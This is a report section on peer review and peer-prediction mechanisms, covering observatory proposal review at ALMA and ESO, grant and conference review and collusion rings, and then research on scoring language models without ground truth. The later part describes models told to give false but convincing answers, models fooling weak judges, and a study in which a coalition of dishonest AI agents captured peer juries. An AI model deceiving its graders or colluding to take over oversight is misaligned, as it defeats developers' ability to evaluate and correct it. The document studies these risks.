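In 2015, Gemini became the first observatory to adopt distributed review, according to *The First Results of Distributed Peer Review at ESO Show Promising Outcomes* (Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues, 2023). It introduced the method for its Fast Turnaround programme, which has monthly rounds and can use at most 10 per cent of telescope time (*Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, 2020). Each applicant reviews up to about ten proposals, and Gemini drops the applicant's own proposal if the reviews are late.

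*The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes an earlier trial in which the leaders of some Canadian proposals reviewed one another while the usual committee also graded the proposals. The two sets of judgements were somewhat correlated, and they agreed on the weakest proposals. But the trial could not show whether peers would have recognised the best proposals, because the applicants whom the committee rated highest did not take part. Some who declined said they expected to get top-priority time anyway.

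#### ALMA

The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio observatory in Chile, has gone much further. In 2019 it needed 158 reviewers, three times as many as in 2011, on 25 panels. After a pilot with 249 proposals, it used distributed review for 1,497 proposals in 2021 (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022, *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*). Since 2022 it has used the method for all proposals except those for Large Programs, which make up about 2 per cent of the total.

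ALMA's current rules apply to proposals that request less than 50 hours on its main array. Each team names a member to rank ten other proposals from 1 to 10 and comment on them. Reviewers can then read one another's anonymous comments and revise their rankings. A team whose reviewer misses the first deadline may have its proposal disqualified, which happened to only one team in 2021. Someone who reviews for several proposals gets a separate set of ten for each, up to three sets (Corvillón 2026, *ALMA Proposal Review*). ALMA received a record 1,843 proposals in 2026 (ALMA 2026).

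These rules are not impartial, since reviewers rank their own competitors, but each reviewer has little influence. ALMA normalises the rankings within each of five scientific categories, so a proposal competes mainly with others in its category. If the categories are equally large, each has about 360 proposals, and a reviewer with one set of ten can gain at most ten places. The gain would usually be much smaller, because most of the ten are already far ahead of or far behind the reviewer's own proposal, and the reviewer has to rank one of them first.

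ALMA could remove even this incentive by using the ranking-based mechanism, which would accept only applicants who would be in the top 15 per cent of their category no matter what they themselves reported. If each reviewer had one set, this might leave up to ten of about 54 places in each category unfilled.

ALMA instead discards each proposal's worst rank before averaging the rest. If nine reviewers rank a proposal third and a rival ranks it tenth, its average is 3.0 instead of 3.7. This protects a proposal against one hostile reviewer but not against two, and it doesn't correct for a friend who ranks the proposal first. It can also remove honest dissent, because if only one of the ten reviewers notices a fatal flaw, that reviewer's rank is discarded. Unlike Merrifield and Saari's bonus, however, the rule doesn't penalise the reviewer for dissenting, and the applicant still receives the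 reviewer's comment.

#### Agreement with panels

In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) compared five years of distributed review with eight years of panel review. They converted panel members' scores into simulated rankings of ten proposals to put the two on the same scale.

| | Distributed review | Panels before discussion | Panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
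| Typical spread of the ranks a proposal receives (standard deviation) | 2.63 | 2.59 | 2.40 |
| How often two reviewers put the same two proposals in the same order | 56–57% | 56–57% | 63–71% |

Random rankings would agree 50 per cent of the time, so individual reviewers agree only slightly more often than chance. Under distributed review, about a quarter of proposals were ranked first by one reviewer and last by another. Panel members disagreed just as much before they met, so distributed review doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement. Panel members agreed more after discussion, but this does not show that their judgments became more accurate.

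The broad pattern of results also changed little. Proposals from North America and Europe still did better than average, and the top 15 per cent covered as wide a range of scientific topics as before. The most experienced applicants lost some of their advantage, but Carpenter and Corvillón attribute this to anonymity, because the decline began when ALMA started hiding who led each proposal, before it adopted distributed review.

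ALMA introduced full anonymity together with distributed review, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Panels and peers also judged different proposals in different years, so the results show that the two systems produce similar statistics, but not that they would choose the same proposals.

The figures can't rule out some dishonesty or carelessness either. If one reviewer in ten had ranked proposals at random, agreement between reviewers would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

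Such low agreement would also make Merrifield and Saari's bonus unreliable. They tested it in a simulation with 100 applicants who could not distinguish proposals within ten places of each other but ranked all others correctly. Two such reviewers would put about 90 per cent of pairs in the same order. With that much agreement, the score clearly separated competent reviewers from those who ranked at random or in reverse.

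If opinions follow a normal distribution, a careful reviewer of ten proposals at ALMA's level of agreement would score about 0.49 on average, and one who ranked them at random would score 0.34. The random reviewer would outscore the careful one more than a fifth of the time. ALMA does not use a bonus of this kind, and Donovan Meyer and colleagues note that such a bonus could penalise honest differences of opinion.

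#### The European Southern Observatory

ESO ran a voluntary experiment with 172 proposals and then adopted distributed review in 2022. Until 2025 it used the method for proposals requesting less than 16 hours, which made up about half of all proposals but only 20 per cent of the allocated time (Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues 2025). For the observing year that began in May 2026, ESO received 1,285 proposals and sent about 70 per cent of them to distributed review. Panels still reviewed the larger requests, which accounted for 76 per cent of the time (ESO 2025).

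ESO also requires applicants to deliver ten reviews for each proposal they submit, and it automatically rejects the proposals of anyone who doesn't. It now waits until after the submission deadline to set the time limit that determines whether peers or a panel will judge a proposal, so applicants can't choose their judges by requesting less telescope time.

Unlike ALMA, ESO asks for grades, from 1 (outstanding) to 5 (unsuitable). Grades let reviewers say that all ten proposals are good, but they also let a reviewer mark all ten down. Olckers and Walsh describe how grades can even reverse a ranking that everyone agrees on when a mechanism ignores self-assessments. Suppose A gives itself 9 out of 10 and B 8, while B gives A 6 and itself 5. Both think A is better, but without the self-assessments B wins by 8 to 6 because A grades more generously. Using ten reviewers per proposal reduces this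 problem but does not eliminate it.

Jerabkova and colleagues found that peers in the first two rounds graded much as panel members do before discussion. ESO then adjusted the peers' grades to match the average and spread of the panels' grades.

#### Are the reviews any good?

The threat of losing a proposal gets reviews in on time, but it doesn't make reviewers careful. Asking applicants to rate the reviews they receive is a poor way to measure care, since applicants at ALMA gave better ratings to comments that came with a favourable rank. In 2025 ALMA instead asked reviewers to assess other reviewers' comments on proposals they had read themselves, without showing them the ranks. They rated 54 per cent of the comments as high quality, 36 per cent as adequate and 10 per cent as low quality. Students' comments were rated about as highly as those by senior researchers.

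Only 21 per cent of eligible reviewers took part in this survey, and they were more engaged than the rest, which may have affected their ratings. Even if the 10 per cent figure is right, an applicant who receives ten comments has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one that is bad. A panel sends only one joint report, so distributed review can annoy more applicants even if the average comment is no worse.

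At ESO, applicants found peers' comments more useful than panels' comments, especially when they had been rejected. This may be partly because they received up to ten comments from peers instead of one from a panel. Panels' comments also improved somewhat after distributed review halved the panels' workload. A fair comparison should count this improvement as a benefit of distributed review.

At ALMA, reviewers can revise their ranks in a second stage, after reading what others wrote, but they changed only 6.5 per cent of them, usually by one place. ALMA's scientific advisory committee has recommended that the observatory consider making this stage mandatory (ASAC, 2026). Requiring it might help a reviewer who has noticed a fatal flaw to persuade the others, which would be more useful than rewarding reviewers for agreeing from the start.

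### Research grants

Funders have much less evidence. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation tried Merrifield and Saari's design on 131 applications from volunteers in one engineering division, each of whom reviewed seven other applications, but it published no report. The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a similar pilot in 2016 and did not publish its results either. The most direct test of the consensus bonus with real money at stake therefore left almost no public evidence about whether the bonus improved reviews or discouraged dissent.

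The Volkswagen Foundation has been more open about its trial. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, by Stafford, Butters and colleagues, uses statistical and qualitative methods to compare distributed review with a traditional panel. UKRI's trial, described at the start of this report, should add to the evidence.

Funders should be cautious about relying on the observatories' results in the meantime. ALMA has more than a thousand reviewers, so each has little influence on the overall outcome. In a grant programme with 30 applicants who each review ten others, a reviewer can affect the results of about a third of their competitors. Applicants in a small field may also recognise one another's proposals even when names are removed, which makes it easier to return favours or settle scores.

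### Strategy or honest disagreement

Even a large set of records may not be enough to explain why reviewers judge as they do. In 2021 ALMA matched most proposals to reviewers with the right expertise, but 799 assignments were in related areas outside the reviewer's declared expertise. Donovan Meyer and colleagues found that reviewers gave these proposals better ranks than chance would explain. Reviewers may have marked down rivals in their own field or found it easier to see the weaknesses of work they understood.

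A change in how ALMA ranks proposals may help explain the gap. In 2021 ALMA put all proposals into one list without normalising by category, so reviewers competed as much with proposals from other fields as with those from their own. From 2023 it normalised within categories, which gave reviewers a stronger reason to mark down proposals in their own field. Strategy would be the more likely explanation if the gap grew after the change, and honest differences in expertise would be more likely if it stayed the same.

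The promotion study by Huang and co-authors provides stronger evidence of strategy, because the firm's rules identify who is competing with whom. The 432 employees marked down rivals who had met the other requirements for promotion and overrated colleagues who had not yet met them. The overrating is hard to explain by general strictness but makes sense as strategy, because generous grades for people who can't be promoted do little harm to the rater's own chances and make the low grades less conspicuous.

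Raters may still have had innocent motives, such as sympathy for struggling colleagues or a belief that people who met the targets quickly did so by neglecting the rest of the team. The best check would be to compare the grades the same person receives from rivals with those from colleagues at other levels who have nothing to gain.

### Good judges or good rules

In community programmes, it is often unclear whether a good result is due to the people who made the decisions or to the rules they followed. In Malawi, the government asked village chiefs to choose the recipients of food aid and subsidised farm supplies. Basurto, Dupas and Robinson (2020) found in *Decentralization and Efficiency of Subsidy Targeting* that the chiefs favoured their relatives but still tended to give the farm subsidies to households that could use them most productively. A government that only wanted to reach the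 poorest would count some of these choices as mistakes, although they increased the value of the subsidy.

*Targeting Credit through Community Members* (Vera-Cossio, 2022) studied a large programme in Thailand in which committees of villagers allocated loans. Households with connections to the village elite were more likely to receive loans, and the loans did not go mainly to poor households or to the most productive ones.

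We cannot conclude that chiefs are better than committees, because the two programmes also differed in what they distributed and what the decision-makers had to gain. A loan committee needs borrowers to repay, whereas a chief distributing a subsidy does not need it back. Committees may lend to people with connections out of favouritism, but also because they know more about them or can more easily make them repay. To find out whether it matters who decides, a government would have to assign chiefs and committees at random to similar villages and have them distribute the same good.

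Neither system is a peer mechanism in the strict sense if the people who decide can't receive the good themselves. Such a system is closer to a jury mechanism, which does nothing to prevent favouritism.

### Courses and conferences

Online courses show that peer grades can be inaccurate even when rivalry is weak. Unless an instructor grades on a curve, students gain nothing from giving a classmate a low mark. Piech and co-authors (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, analysed 63,199 peer grades from an online course on human-computer interaction. They estimated each grader's generosity and reliability, and found that correcting for differences in both made the grades substantially more accurate. An institution that saw only the uncorrected grades might mistake a strict grader for a dishonest one.

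Olckers and Walsh cite an account of another peer-grading system in which students were uneasy about ranking their classmates. The students felt that a ranking could not distinguish two nearly equal submissions from a pair in which one was excellent and the other did not work at all. Grades can express this difference, but they must be corrected for graders' generosity.

Academic conferences depend on authors to review one another's papers. ICLR and ACL, two large conferences on machine learning and language processing, ask for one author of each submission to serve as a reviewer, but accept only those with a qualifying record. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports that about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no such author.

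Conference decisions vary a great deal even without manipulation. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same sample of papers. Both times, the second committee rejected about half the papers the first had accepted. With this much disagreement, a reviewer can easily pass off an unjustified favourable review as a difference of opinion.

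*Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes groups of authors who told one another the titles of their papers, hid their conflicts of interest, asked to review each other's work, and then wrote favourable reviews. Many conferences let reviewers bid for papers they would like to review, which made it easier for members of a ring to be assigned each other's papers.

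Random assignment would make collusion harder, but it would help less in a small field. If a conference assigned ten of 1,600 papers to each reviewer at random, a member of a ring would have a 0.6 per cent chance of getting a particular accomplice's paper. If the ten were drawn from only 30 papers within the reviewer's expertise, the chance would be about a third. Conferences and observatories therefore have to choose between giving papers to the people who understand them best and making collusion difficult.

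## Tests with language models

Developers of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, need to tell good answers from bad ones to train and evaluate their models, but there may be no trusted answer to a hard question. Peer prediction was meant to solve this problem. Developers commonly have another language model judge the answers instead. This works if the judge can spot the mistakes, but a model graded by a weaker judge can learn to write answers that are convincing and wrong.

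*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) drew on peer prediction to evaluate language models' judgements without correct answers to compare them with. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train a model as well as for evaluation.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Their method rewards a model if its answer helps a third model predict what another model will say.

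1. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question separately.
2. A third model, the predictor, estimates how likely the target was to give the answer it gave. It does this once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it.
3. The source earns the logarithm of the later estimate minus the logarithm of the earlier one.

If the source's answer raises the predictor's probability for the target's answer from 20 to 40 per cent, the source earns ln 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 20 to 10 per cent, the source loses 0.69. If the probability doesn't change, the source earns 0. Every model takes turns as source and target. Under ideal conditions, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers, which is also the basis of the rules for many questions.

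The answers are typically explanations of 300 to 1,000 words. The predictor also sees three other questions with both models' answers, which can indicate how the target tends to respond. It estimates the probability of the target's whole text, so the reasoning counts for much more than the final answer.

Qiu and colleagues call the predictor an "expert", but it can be far weaker than the other models, and it doesn't need information about whether an answer is right.

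### What the theory guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models, including the predictor, share a prior about how their answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. This is because altering an answer cannot make it more informative about the other answers. The predictor maximizes its reward by giving honest probabilities, since a proper scoring rule determines that reward.

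The guarantee is Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), which means that honest reporting maximizes a model's expected score when the other models also report honestly. It doesn't cover collusion. Dishonest equilibria can also score as high as honest ones. For example, the scores would stay the same if every model swapped "true" and "false" and the predictor accounted for the swap.

Models trained on different data may not share a prior. Qiu and colleagues show that honesty is still approximately optimal if the models and predictors come from the same population, their beliefs don't differ too much, and there are enough of them. The number needed can be very large. Suppose that one answer never changes the probability of another by more than a factor of 2.7, and that two models' estimates never differ by more than the same factor. The developer tolerates a gain of 0.1 from lying and a 5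 per cent chance that the guarantee fails. With four possible answers, their formula requires about 1,500 models and as many predictors. For free text of about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover experiments with a handful of models.

A shared prior also implies that two models scored against each other would always receive the same score, however much better one of them was. This is because, by Bayes' rule, if A's answer doubles the probability of B's, then B's answer doubles the probability of A's. With three models, A outscores B only if A's answer is more closely related to C's than B's is. Qiu and colleagues report that their method often distinguishes an honest model from a deceptive one when there are only two. This success must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as errors in the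 predictor's probabilities.

### A weak predictor compared with a weak judge

To test resistance to deception, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. These models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's ability. The predictors and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. Judges scored each answer from 1 to 10.

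When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's marks were a worse guide to honesty than random guessing. Peer prediction worked well even when the model was more than 100 times the predictor's size, and it improved as the size gap grew. Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

They explain that a strong predictor gains little from the source because it can work out the target's answer by itself. A weak predictor has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a false one does more harm.

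The pattern is uneven, however. In a comparison of honest and deceptive versions of the same model, a predictor with 0.36 billion parameters gave the honest version of a 3-billion model the higher score on 80 per cent of questions. A 7-billion predictor did equally well with a 1.5-billion model, although here the predictor was the larger of the two. A 3-billion predictor favoured the honest version of a 7-billion model only 44 per cent of the time. All these models are also far weaker than the best ones in late 2026, which may deceive more skilfully.

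Peer prediction is less reliable as a measure of correctness. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right, for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
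| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The correlations are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. But the negative correlations mean that wrong answers tended to score higher. A developer with a capable judge should therefore use it. Without one, the developer must choose a predictor, and Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on questions with known answers. The method then still needs some ground truth, and the predictor that does best on those questions may not do best on harder ones.

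Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### Training a model on the score

A payment can motivate a person to be honest, but a score affects a language model only if the developer trains the model on it or the model tries to raise its score while answering. Otherwise the score is only a measurement, and a theorem about incentives doesn't show how accurate it is. Qiu and colleagues found that scores could still be informative without such training, since larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family.

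For the training experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They collected new answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. A predictor with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

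This restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than having a judge choose the preferred answers, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But similar training had little effect on ordinary models, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can repair a damaged model, but not that it can make a sound one more truthful.

Three of the four copies were honest, so a rule that favoured whichever answer was most like the others would also have favoured honesty. Qiu and colleagues addressed this in separate evaluations with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families. A weak predictor still did well, but those evaluations didn't involve retraining.

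The proportion of deceptive models can greatly affect whether honest answers score higher. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four models were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers still tended to score higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

### Models that learn from one another

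Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had one model propose answers and three others judge whether the answers were correct. Each judge received a determinant score based on how its verdicts related to the other judges' verdicts. Each judge then adjusted its probability of giving each verdict to raise that score, without changing its parameters. The majority verdict determined the final answer.

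On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this way of combining the models achieved 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for the best alternative. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the figures were 87 and 78 per cent. The best judge alone scored 63 per cent on MMLU and 83 per cent on ARC-Challenge, so the gains over using that model were 8 and 4 points. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, accuracy rose from 18 to 23 per cent, still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

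The two weaker judges improved the most, from 57 and 60 per cent on ARC-Challenge to 86 per cent each. Chen and colleagues attribute this to models learning from their peers' reliable signals. Kong's proof that honesty is optimal doesn't cover such learning, because it assumes that each agent uses one strategy for all questions. Here, a judge can adjust each verdict separately, so it can raise its score by adopting its peers' verdict, whether or not that verdict is right.

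In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models solve mathematical problems in turn, each seeing the earlier solutions. The last solution served as the reference. An earlier solution scored well if it made the model that wrote it much more likely to produce the reference. Each model then trained on its own solutions, with more weight on those that scored badly. The order of the models changed between rounds.

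The table gives the three models' average accuracy. For comparison, it includes training on solutions that agreed with the majority.

| Test | Before training | Training on majority solutions | Peer-Predictive Self-Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq (simultaneous equations) | 15.6% | 15.6% | 18.6% |
| MATH-500-Numeric (harder problems) | 26.0% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic in words) | 64.5% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

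Feng and colleagues tested the models on the same problems they had trained them on, though the training did not use the correct answers, so the gains may not carry over to new problems.

It is also unclear why the method works. The formula gives extra weight to low-scoring solutions. Training a model on a solution makes the model more likely to write it again, so this weighting reinforces the least informative solutions the most, although Feng and colleagues describe it as a stronger correction. Repeating the experiment with equal weights would show whether the score contributes anything.

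### Rewarding reports about goals and abilities

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) is a theoretical paper that uses peer prediction to discover models' preferences and capabilities. Its mechanism resembles Crémer and McLean's side bets.

In their example, each of two models has a private type, H or L. Half the time, conditions are good and both models are H. Otherwise, conditions are bad and only one, chosen at random, is H. The developer wants both models to act in good conditions and neither to act in bad ones, but each model always prefers to act. An H model assigns a probability of two-thirds to the other being H, and an L model assigns a probability of 1.

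The developer asks each model for its type and uses a proper scoring rule to reward the belief that goes with the reported type. An H model scores 5/9 on average if it is honest and 1/3 if it lies. An L model scores 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it lies. Lying lowers the score by 2/9 in both cases. The developer then adds a reward that cancels each model's preference for acting and an unlimited penalty for disobedience, so both models report honestly and do as instructed.

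Bergemann and colleagues prove that this approach can produce any behaviour the models are capable of, provided that different types always hold different beliefs about the other models and rewards can be as large as necessary. The need for large rewards is less of an obstacle in training than in an auction, because a training reward is a number that can be increased without spending money. The condition on beliefs is harder to meet, since an honest model and a deceptive one may hold the same beliefs about the other models.

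The developer must also know what each type believes. Qiu and colleagues avoid this requirement by having the predictor supply the probabilities.

### Mistakes that models share

Language models often learn from similar text, so they may make the same mistakes even when they answer separately. Chen and colleagues nevertheless assume that their judges' errors are independent once the truth is known, on the grounds that the judges process each question separately.

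A shared mistake can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. Suppose that X is a wrong answer and Y is the right one. On half of the questions a misconception is widespread and 80 per cent of models answer X, while on the rest only 20 per cent do. A predictor that can't distinguish these cases assigns a 50 per cent probability to the target answering X. This probability rises to 68 per cent if the source answers X and falls to 32 per cent if the source answers Y. Where the misconception is widespread, a source that answers X scores 0.16 on average, while one that answers Y scores −0.30.

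Several studies have found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this happens more with more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine model judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones.

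Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models on claims known to be true or false. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same 4 per cent. At an error correlation of 0.36, this overlap rises to 9.8 per cent, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 8.2 per cent.

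Gorbett and colleagues measured these two average correlations, within and across model families, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. The actual rates of joint error were 9.8 and 8.9 per cent. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse. When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted were false.

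Without knowing the truth, a developer can catch some errors that models share by also asking them about the opposite claim. If two models each accept both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

These studies measured agreement, which is not quite the same as a peer-prediction score. A correct answer that explains a common mistake well could help the predictor foresee the target's wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that a model that solves a tricky problem can often predict where others will go wrong. But a predictor with 135 million parameters may not be able to follow such an explanation.

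Shared misconceptions would also explain the negative correlation in general knowledge, although Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ more outside science and mathematics. A more direct test would be to take questions that most models get wrong in the same way and check whether a model with the right answer scores higher or lower than the rest.

### Using scores to choose between models

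All these methods score a model's own answer, whereas peer value ignores an agent's own report. A rule that used peer-prediction scores to decide which model to deploy would therefore not be impartial.

A developer could instead have other models review a model's work and ignore its reports about itself. That would remove the direct incentive to misreport but not the risk of collusion, which no DIC rule that uses agents' reports can fully prevent. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, a Google DeepMind study of 100 AI agents found that a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over the juries that decided sanctions, and that independent juries resisted takeover better.
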